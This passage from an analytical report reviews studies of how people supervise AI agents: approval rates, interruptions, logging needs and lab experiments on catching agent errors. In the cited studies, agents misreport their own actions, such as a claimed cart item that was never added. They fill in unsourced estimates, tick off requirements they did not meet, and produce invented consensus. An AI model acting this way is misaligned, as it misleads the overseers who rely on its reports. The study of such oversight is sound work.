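The developers in these interviews decided for themselves how closely to supervise, but when a company deploys an agent for its staff or customers, the builders usually decide in advance. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked builders how they make this decision. From April to November 2025 they collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use, and they interviewed 20 teams.

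Among the 60 deployed systems with an answer to this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks beforehand. For example, one agent that helped clinicians obtain insurance approval always looked up the coverage, reviewed medical necessity and identified risks, in that order. At another company, the agent recommended how to handle a technical incident, and an engineer carried out the recommendation.

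Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% said that experts, operators or users checked outputs for correctness. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge, so the answers don't show that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", as the paper's abstract states. Two of the interviewed teams sent outputs to an expert when the judging model had low confidence, and also had people check a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because a judging model can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

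With random samples of this size, the margin of error would be about 12 points on the 68% and 15 points on the 74%. The real uncertainty is greater because Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and events about agents. The survey also doesn't separate multi-agent tools from single-agent ones. A single agent can call several models, so the roughly 59% of systems that used more than one model may not all be multi-agent.

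The figures on steps may already be out of date. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The median stayed at about 45 seconds.

A limit of ten steps guarantees that the agent stops, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the work.

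### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

By default, Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, because careful and careless users can have the same rate. For example, two users might each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them for harmful actions, and approve 930. One reads every request and refuses the 30 harmful ones, plus 40 that she would rather handle differently. The other refuses 70 at random, which stops about two of the harmful ones.

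Users can also turn on full auto-approve, and the agent then acts without asking. In the study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it stops.)

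The Decoder, a news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", while Anthropic stresses that they do interrupt more. Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubles but only rises from about 5% of turns to 9%. A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so experienced users interrupt roughly once every three sessions.

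That later study covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This matches the interviews, in which developers worked hard on the plan and left most of the execution to the agent. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. The typical number was about five for users who seemed to be novices at the task and 12 for experts.

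Anthropic was measuring its own product, and Claude did many of the classifications, including who made each decision. The company also concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents. Interruptions are fairly easy to count, so the conflict of interest matters more for Anthropic's interpretation than for the numbers themselves.

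*SWE-chat*, a Stanford study (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), provides a partial check on Anthropic's findings from outside the company. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent wrote. This is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but the study doesn't break the rate down by experience, so it can't confirm that interruptions increase over time.

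Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in the Stanford data it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. This surprised Baumann and colleagues, and the reason isn't clear. The developers they studied are early adopters working in public, and their data run to September 2026, so both the users and the software differ from those in Anthropic's study.

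Baumann and colleagues also counted how often users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. Users objected in one of these ways after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. A language model classified the objections, so the exact figure is uncertain, but misclassification alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

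### Have people stopped checking?

People may be approving so much because they no longer check. Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this explanation, but less strongly than it first appears to.

In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these percentages also hold for experienced users, they interrupt Claude to give it context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

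It is also unclear whether the same people both auto-approve and interrupt in the same sessions. Suppose nobody interrupts auto-approved sessions. If new users interrupt in 6.25% of turns in the other 80% of their sessions, and experienced users interrupt in 15% of turns in the other 60% of theirs, the overall rates are 5% and 9%. These match Anthropic's totals, even though nobody in this example is watching the auto-approved runs. The example is extreme, but publishing separate interruption rates for auto-approved sessions would rule it out.

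The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Anthropic's comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default setting they never liked.

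The interviews and the Stanford data fit a third explanation better, at least for programming. Many developers seem to have moved their checking to the end of the task. They rarely watch the agent work, occasionally interrupt it, and often object once they see the result. This works well when a fault is obvious and easy to undo, which is more often true of code than of an email already sent to a customer.

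User oversight works less well for faults that nobody sees when they run the program. In the Stanford data, users objected about equally often whether or not the agent had written nearly all the code. But when the agent had written nearly all of it, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent had both contributed. The projects and developers differ, so this doesn't prove that weaker checking caused the difference, but it is what we would expect if people object mainly to what they can see.

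The contrast between production code and prototypes suggests that the same developer may also check carefully in one session and barely at all in the next. An average over millions of sessions hides this variation. A 9% interruption rate would be reassuring if the interruptions were concentrated in risky work, but much less so if they mostly came from people tired of waiting.

### What logs would need to record

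To distinguish people who have stopped checking from people who now interrupt when necessary, a log would have to record how the person responded to each agent action and whether the action was right.

| What the log records | Expected if people have stopped checking | Expected if they interrupt when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether auto-approve was on during each turn | Few interruptions while it is on | At least as many interruptions as when it is off |
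| How long the user took to approve, and whether she opened the details | Equally quick approval of harmless and risky actions | Slower approval of risky actions |
| What the agent was doing when the user interrupted | Interruptions mostly follow delays | Interruptions mostly follow mistakes |
| Which actions were wrong | Most wrong actions run to completion | Users stop many wrong actions in time |

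The log should also record whether a person, a saved rule or, in Claude Code's newer "auto mode", a classifier approved each action. Otherwise, nobody can tell later how much of the oversight was human. Following the same users over several months would show whether people change their habits or whether the cautious ones leave.

Existing collections of sessions capture only part of how developers oversee agents. *SWE-chat* records prompts, replies, tool calls and, for some agents, the transcripts of subagents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 *SWE-chat* sessions with 14,789 from another source, which also consist of prompts, replies and tool calls. From these records, a researcher can see that a developer typed "looks good" but not whether she had opened the file.

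The hardest part is establishing which actions were wrong, because corrections reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A company could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of sessions, including those that ended without complaint. Laboratory studies avoid the problem because researchers plant the errors themselves.

Multi-agent tools make the record harder to assemble. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent handed at least one task to a subagent. A complete log therefore has to show whether a person or another agent approved each step. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same run, so the customers would have to label them.

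Such a log would record the developer's actions as well as the agents'. If her employer can see that she approved a risky command in half a second, she may learn to wait ten seconds before clicking, whether or not she reads the command.

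## Whether people find errors in an agent's record: laboratory studies

In 2026, three research groups ran laboratory studies in which they could count the mistakes people overlooked. Participants in all three projects accepted many wrong results, often after looking at material that could have warned them. Each system appeared to its user as a single agent, so the experiments test how well people check an agent's work but not how well they follow messages between agents.

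### Using Magentic-UI as it is

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a research tool that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. A team of agents does the work, but the interface presents them as one assistant.

The trace is a column of text that starts with the user's request and the plan, then describes each action, and ends with the final answer. Collapsing a step of the plan replaces its actions with a short summary. Next to the text, the user can watch the browser live or page through screenshots from the run, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. A patient reader could check a lot of the agent's work this way.

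In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used an unmodified version of Magentic-UI. They were familiar with agents but new to this tool, and each ran three tasks at once. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and refuse important actions, so the results below reflect the actions of both the person and the agent.

| Task | Wrong outcomes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
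| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The order included side dishes |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetiser section |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a ticket price it couldn't find |

Only one of the ten recipe lists was fully correct, but the researchers marked generously. They also accepted three incomplete lists that were still reasonable, and one with an error that the participant had noticed and didn't mind. Another participant considered five of the six recipes "probably good enough", although the request was for all of them.

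In the failed pizza order, the participant did check the log. It listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI's text is the agent's own description of what it did, so even a careful reader could miss this error without looking at the cart.

Nine of the 12 participants found the text, plans or screenshots too long or repetitive. Some looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. This saves time but catches only errors that are visible in the answer.

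### How a hidden assumption passes review

The aquarium task asked how much a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. To use invented prices, suppose a day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the five-year-old, and a pass costs $110 for an adult and $80 for the five-year-old. The toddler gets in free. Day tickets for four visits cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440 and the passes cost 110 + 110 + 80 = $300, so the family saves $140.

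If the agent can't find the price of the child's day ticket and uses $20, four visits come to $400 and the saving to $100. The arithmetic is correct, the adult prices match the screenshots, and a careful person would follow the same plan. The only fault is that the $20 has no source, while several other numbers do. In the study, the agent estimated the child's price in six of the ten failed attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them then got the right answer.

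A wrong assumption about where the family lives is even harder to spot. The aquarium's website has a box that Washington residents can tick for a different price. If residents paid $30 and $22, four visits would cost $328 and the passes would save only $28, which might change the family's mind. An agent that leaves the box unticked can still support every figure with a screenshot, so to find the problem the user has to think of a choice she wasn't offered. Two participants noticed that the agent had treated them as non-residents, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to produce them.

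On a children's museum website that lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently treated the user as a resident. This assumption seems to have depended on the page's layout rather than anything about the family.

The aquarium also charged different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. The request didn't specify which one to use, so checking couldn't have shown which was correct. Participants liked it when the agent asked questions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every such choice would be too much.

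### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

To make review easier, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run. A flowchart showed the main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation display explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one completed, followed by the assumptions behind the answer, but left out the order of events. In the aquarium example, one assumption would be that "the family does not live in Washington".

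Twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, used these displays to judge whether answers were correct. The full trace remained available.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
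| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence because each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. If one of the flowchart's two wrong answers was so convincing that nobody doubted it, the flowchart could not have scored much above 50%, however good it was. People also spent longer with the specification, and the extra time may have helped. After the study had begun, the researchers decided to count "insufficient information" as a correct judgement on some tasks.

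When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process was logical or that they would have done much the same. A bad process is a good reason to distrust an answer, but judging the process doesn't show whether each step succeeded. For example, "Look up the child's ticket price" looks like a sensible step in a flowchart even if the agent never found the price.

Supporting evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they thought of. Users can miss errors that involve criteria they don't think to check.

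People also use the process to find mistakes, so hiding it isn't a solution. One participant rejected an answer after seeing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, although the task required it. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One complained that the specification left the context "torn apart". Participants liked the original trace least overall, but on average those who were asked ranked it best for checking.

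### Faster checking, but no more errors found

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark each one it had left unknown, and a red cross each one it had contradicted. Clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with a copy of the original display and four with the new one. The agent's answer was wrong in half the runs. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely.

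Participants judged 35 of the 48 answers correctly (73%) with the original display and 37 (77%) with the new one. According to the published averages, the new display made no difference to how many errors they found, since they rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

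It did seem to save time. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original. The researchers express such differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of individual results:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is their pooled standard deviation, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the effect. For two separate groups with n₁ and n₂ results, J is approximately 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂ − 2) − 1). Here the difference between the averages is −41 seconds, and dividing it by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67. With 13 results in each group, J is 0.97, so g is −0.65, where the minus sign means less time.

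By convention, a g of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the times follow bell curves, a g of −0.65 means that a randomly chosen time with the new display is shorter than one with the original about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The effect on overall accuracy was only g = 0.18. The largest effect (g = 0.85) was on the confidence of people who had just accepted a wrong answer, which rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7.

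With the new display, people's confidence no longer helped to identify wrong answers, which is worse than a general rise in confidence. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, whose average confidence was about 5, so hesitation hinted that the answer might be wrong. With the new display, average confidence was 4.8 for people who accepted wrong answers and 4.7 for people who accepted right ones.

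The researchers suspect that the green ticks were partly responsible. The researchers had prepared the markings by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still received a tick. One participant said that a tick looks 100% confident. If software generated the markings instead, it could add its own mistakes.

With so few judgements, all of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, so there may have been no saving. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be almost zero or very large. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculations treat judgements from the same person as independent. With 24 wrong answers per display, the study could have missed a true improvement of 25 percentage points in error finding. Many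 participants also redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said that they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

### When a diagram helps

A diagram did much better in a study of 20 people who used AI agents at least weekly. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Trace2Flow, which turns a finished run by one agent into a graph of connected steps. Users can open a step to see its inputs, settings and outputs, and can run it again. Participants reviewed some runs with the graph and others with only a chat view, which contained the prompt, a progress checklist and the final output.

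They recognised that the task had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

| Task | What went wrong | Chat view only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen CVs for a job in Europe | The agent treated a fictional place as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles by topic | The prompt swapped the destinations of the two groups | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books in spreadsheets | The prompt left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
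| Record new customer reviews | The agent added the old reviews again | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph was most useful when the mistake changed its shape. One participant saw two branches leading to two sheets and realised that "there should be a third branch". In the reviews case, most people overlooked the missing link between reading the old entries and selecting the new ones. Some mistakes, such as a fictional town, don't change the graph at all.

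These results are compatible with the flowchart's poor score in the Magentic-UI study, which compared the flowchart with other summaries and let everyone open the full trace. Wu and colleagues compared their graph with a view that offered little detail about individual steps, and each box in the graph gave access to the underlying data. Two of the four errors in their study were also of a kind that diagrams show well.

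Every run that participants reviewed contained an error, however, so a participant who rejected every run would have had a perfect score. The graph may have made people better at telling good runs from bad ones, or just more suspicious, and including some correct runs would have shown which.

The researchers also recorded how participants checked for errors. Those who looked only at the output succeeded in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed that nothing was wrong. Those who looked at both the output and the graph without comparing them succeeded in 4 of 8 sessions. Participants succeeded most often when they compared sources with each other, such as the wording of the prompt with the rows in the spreadsheet. They did so in 23 sessions and succeeded in 17, including 6 of the 10 without the graph. Those who looked only at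 the graph failed in both sessions.

People should probably compare sources, but these results don't show how much comparing helps. The participants chose their own methods, and someone who already suspects a mistake has more reason to compare. To measure the effect of comparing, researchers would have to assign the method at random.

Participants then did a similar task, either by adapting the graph or by writing a new prompt with the old one for reference. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with the prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reusing a run in either form can repeat an error that nobody noticed the first time.

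### Checks that could not have revealed the defect

Programmers can test an agent's result, which someone pricing aquarium tickets cannot do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a single coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the supplied checks. In the remaining two, it failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants had to get a passing result before submitting the code, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

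They found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable outcome.

One task was to calculate a member's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would, because the program returns 50 instead of zero, but the participant still has to realise that 50 is wrong.

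| How the checking ended | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Used only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one at fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a check specific to the task | 26 |
| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

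In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. But in 65 of the 71 cases people did more than the mandatory check, so a record of their activity would have looked adequate. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests.

Dissanayake and colleagues had heard about this kind of activity in earlier interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One described long exchanges of little more than "yes", "no" and a request to fix whatever hadn't worked. Another would ask an agent to build something, then check a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

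More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants did six tasks in two rounds, and their success rate rose from 28% in the first to 51% in the second. They checked about as often in the second round, but more of their checks led them to the defect. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had turned out, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The improvement suggests that people can learn to check better if somebody tells them what they missed, although developers rarely get that feedback about silent defects at work.

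### Feeling careful and being careful

The researchers distinguish three meanings of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do, such as reading code, rereading the requirements or running tests.
- Effective oversight means that they found the defect and fixed it.

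People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they handed over code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they hadn't.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. But people who gave themselves higher ratings than others didn't tend to check more. A manager could therefore learn something from an employee who says she checked less carefully than usual, but little from one employee rating herself 4 and another 3.

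Some of the people interviewed beforehand knew when they weren't checking. One called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Another said that when they were really busy, they could fail to check without noticing.

Time was the clearest of the behavioural measures. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into correcting and retesting the code, so the difference doesn't show that people who missed a defect would have found it with five more minutes.

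Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they did not (43%). They may have been reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by counting keystrokes would risk giving lower ratings to people who were checking properly. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably indicate success.

### After a visible failure

People may pay more attention after they have seen an agent fail. One interviewee said that a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. An obvious interpretation is that a failure makes people vigilant only until the agent next succeeds.

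The comparison is fragile because the 11 cases came from only six people, most of whom faced two such defects. If one person had fixed both instead of neither, the figure would have been 3 of 11, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The participant-level test gave a p-value of 0.046, meaning that a difference this large would occur in about one in twenty such experiments even if task order had no effect.

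Some defects were also much harder to fix than others. Participants fixed 8% of the instances of one defect and 75% of the instances of another, and different tasks appeared at different positions. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for the possibility that these six people were less careful to begin with.

The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of the failure had simply worn off after one correct task, the rate should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. A success might make people more complacent than they were at the start, though chance seems at least as likely. Participants fixed 40% of all the silent defects that followed a failure, practically the same as before one. (The 40% implies 14 fixes,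 but the separate counts add up to 13, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

### What short experiments leave out

Errors were far more common in these experiments than users would tolerate in a working product. Half the answers were wrong in the test of the new Magentic-UI display, and all the runs that people reviewed with Trace2Flow were wrong. This makes reviewers look more useful than they might be at work. Participants with the original Magentic-UI display rejected 13 in 24 wrong answers and 2 in 24 right ones. If 50 of every 1,000 answers were wrong, a reviewer with the same rates would reject about 27 wrong answers and 79 right ones, so three-quarters of her objections would be false alarms. She may well begin to object less. An experiment of about an hour can't show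 how her checking would change over months of mostly correct results, which is the situation that worried Bainbridge.

Detection at work could be better or worse than these figures suggest. It could be worse because laboratory participants know that their job is to judge the result, while someone who returns from a meeting to find a finished report may not think to check it. It could be better because participants were working on tasks that somebody else had chosen. A developer who has been preparing version 3.2 all week is more likely to notice "3.1" than a stranger would be, and one programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues put in less effort because the tasks felt low stakes.

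The tasks were also short. A team of agents that works for an hour can leave a record much longer than anything participants had to read, and a developer may have several such records to read. The Magentic-UI participants already found theirs too long. The specific mistakes will also become outdated, since some of the runs came from GPT-4o and others from GPT-5. The findings about how people judged them may stay relevant longer, because they depend less on the model.

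### Showing the separate agents and their messages

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes tests in which one agent received a message from another before answering. A wrong message changed the agent's answer in up to 32% of the cases it would have got right by itself. In most of the harmful cases the researchers examined, the agent copied the other agent's answer. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes tests in which researchers deliberately damaged messages between agents. Of the 8,335 resulting failures they analysed, 20.7% remained silent. Neither study had human participants, so they can't show whether a person reading the messages would have caught the problem.

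*Sensemaking in Multi-Agent LLM Interfaces* (Pareek, Govers, Kollerup et al., 2026) comes closer. Participants tried five interfaces that showed the work of several agents in different ways, using them to find information or solve logic problems. How much detail they wanted depended on the task, the interface, their expertise and how much they trusted AI in general. The study was qualitative and examined how people interpreted signs of transparency and trustworthiness. People may prefer a view that doesn't help them find errors, as the confident users of the Magentic-UI checklist illustrate.

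Another experiment tested whether people want to know that the agents disagreed. In a multi-agent debate, several agents argue about a question and a final report summarises the outcome. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026), 33 people compared a report containing an invented compromise with one stating that the agents had not reached one. In a scenario where the debate ended in stalemate, they trusted the report that disclosed the disagreement more, by 3.27 to 2.45 on a five-point scale, and 25 of the 33 judged it more faithful to the evidence. In a second scenario, about allocating energy, they trusted the two reports about equally. Two-thirds found the reports with the invented consensus more fluent and diplomatic. The respondents could compare both versions, but a user normally gets only one, and if it fluently describes an invented agreement, she has little reason to ask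 for the other.

Both experiments measured what people thought of a display. To test whether seeing the agents helps people catch errors, researchers could give two groups the same set of runs, some containing a mistake. One group would see a single assistant, and the other would see each agent with the messages it received. The set should also include correct runs so that researchers can count false alarms.

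## How much control to give the user: experiments on plans, checkpoints and approvals

A person who spots an error also needs a way to correct it in time. The developer can fix "Version 3.1" in seconds if she notices it in the summariser's draft, but if she first notices it on the company's website, customers may have read it already. Builders therefore have to decide what users may change and when, and each added opportunity to make changes takes some of the user's time.

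Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the browser tool from the laboratory studies, combines most of the possible controls. The orchestrator turns the request into a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit, and nothing runs until she accepts it. During the run she can pause the agents, take over the browser and hand it back. The software asks for her approval before high-stakes actions such as a payment. At the end she can review the agents' actions or ask follow-up questions.

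The orchestrator treats the user as another member of the team and can assign steps to her. A short description instructs it to do this when it needs an answer to a clarifying question or help after other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt people as little as possible, but they had no objective way to identify the right moment and settled on the wording by trying out the system. The rule doesn't help with silent defects. If an agent guesses the price of a ticket and carries on, the orchestrator detects no failure and so has no reason to ask the user.

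Users often know things the agent doesn't, which is a strong reason to give them control. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but if the user knows that only Microsoft's website sells the official charger, she can change that step before the run starts. A user with control can also stop a mistake before other agents build on it.

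The main argument for autonomy is that users are more likely to think about each decision if the agents interrupt them only for the few that need a person, rather than asking them to approve everything. Users also have fewer chances to spoil work that was fine.

### Editing the plan and approving each step

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to complete six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with a single agent built on GPT-3.5. The tasks included setting an alarm, repaying a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

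The researchers wanted to know whether taking part improved people's trust as well as the results. Trusting an agent more is different from trusting it at the right times. Suppose an agent gets half its results right. With interface A, users trust 90% of the right results and 80% of the wrong ones. With interface B, they trust 80% of the right results and 30% of the wrong ones. Users trust more results with A (85% against 55%), but with B they more often decide correctly whether to trust a result (75% of the time against 55%).

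He et al. call trust that matches reliability "calibrated trust". A participant's trust in a result counted as calibrated if she trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one. Her trust in a plan counted as calibrated if she trusted a plan that the researchers rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted one they rated lower. The researchers measured subjective trust separately, with a questionnaire about the assistant as a whole.

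Users' trust was no better calibrated when they took part. In all four groups, trust in the plan was calibrated about half the time, and trust in the result about 65% of the time. Subjective trust didn't differ significantly either. People who edited plans were less confident in them and found the work more demanding, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

The effect on accuracy depended on where the agent went wrong. The table shows how often the run produced a correct result.

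| Task | Weakness of the agent | Neither | Approved steps | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | The plan put both in one step, so the agent did only one | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms | The plan was correct and the agent rarely failed | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | The plan was correct but the agent chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
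| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Letting users edit the plan helped with the faulty currency plan, but some users spoiled good alarm plans. Letting them approve steps helped with the trip, where the plan was correct but a fault appeared during the run. The gains were small, because about nine in ten people who had the chance to repair the currency plan still didn't get a correct result, even though a tutorial had explained the format. The differences between the overall averages were not statistically significant.

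He and colleagues also excluded four participants who had each produced more than three poor plans. Excluding them should have made editing look better, but editing still lowered average plan quality.

The measure of calibrated trust in plans is flawed because it judges trust by the plan's rated quality rather than by whether the plan worked. The credit card plan was imperfect, so the researchers counted people who trusted it as wrong, and only 21% of the fully automatic group counted as well calibrated. But participants were asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, and in that group it did so 78% of the time. By contrast, the trip plan was rated 5, so the 81% who trusted it counted as well calibrated, although 94% of the automatic runs then failed.

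The measure for results avoids this problem, and it also shows no benefit from taking part. For that comparison, the researchers left out cases in which users had made the plan worse. On the trip task, only 37% of the automatic group judged the result correctly, so most of them trusted a bad itinerary.

A good plan was also a poor guarantee. Of the 717 runs with a plan rated 5, 235 still gave a wrong result.

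People who tend to trust automation rated the assistant as much more reliable (a correlation of 0.68), but their trust in the results was slightly less well calibrated (−0.17). The second correlation is weak, but it is a reason not to treat a high trust score as a success.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current agents would fail less often on tasks like these. The study was also unusual in not letting anyone change the plan once the agent had started. Someone who noticed the missing currency transaction during the run could not add it.

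### Working alongside the agent

Cocoa removes that restriction. It is a document editor in which a researcher and a single agent share a plan, for example for a literature search. The researcher can assign each step to herself or the agent, correct the output of one step before the next begins, and change the plan at any time. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, compared it with an ordinary chat window connected to the same underlying agent. (Feng also led the work on the scale of autonomy levels.)

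Sixteen researchers used both versions on open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Ease of use didn't differ significantly, and both versions got 3.5 for general usefulness. Participants spent less of the session just inspecting output with Cocoa (34%) than with the chat (54%), and more of it editing.

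These results are encouraging for people who want to steer an agent, but they don't show that steering improved the research, because Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the lists of papers were more complete or the summaries more accurate. Most participants in the lab also assigned every step to the agent, partly from curiosity and partly because time was short. Some ran one step at a time to check the list of papers before the agent summarised them, while others ran every step and made corrections afterwards. Seven participants then used Cocoa for a week and valued being able to divide the work, but they had no other tool to compare it with.

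*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) measured the quality of the results when a person and a single agent shared a workspace and either could act or send a message at any time. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper and analysing tables of data. The researchers tested the system first with GPT-4o simulating a user who had additional knowledge and preferences, and then with real people.

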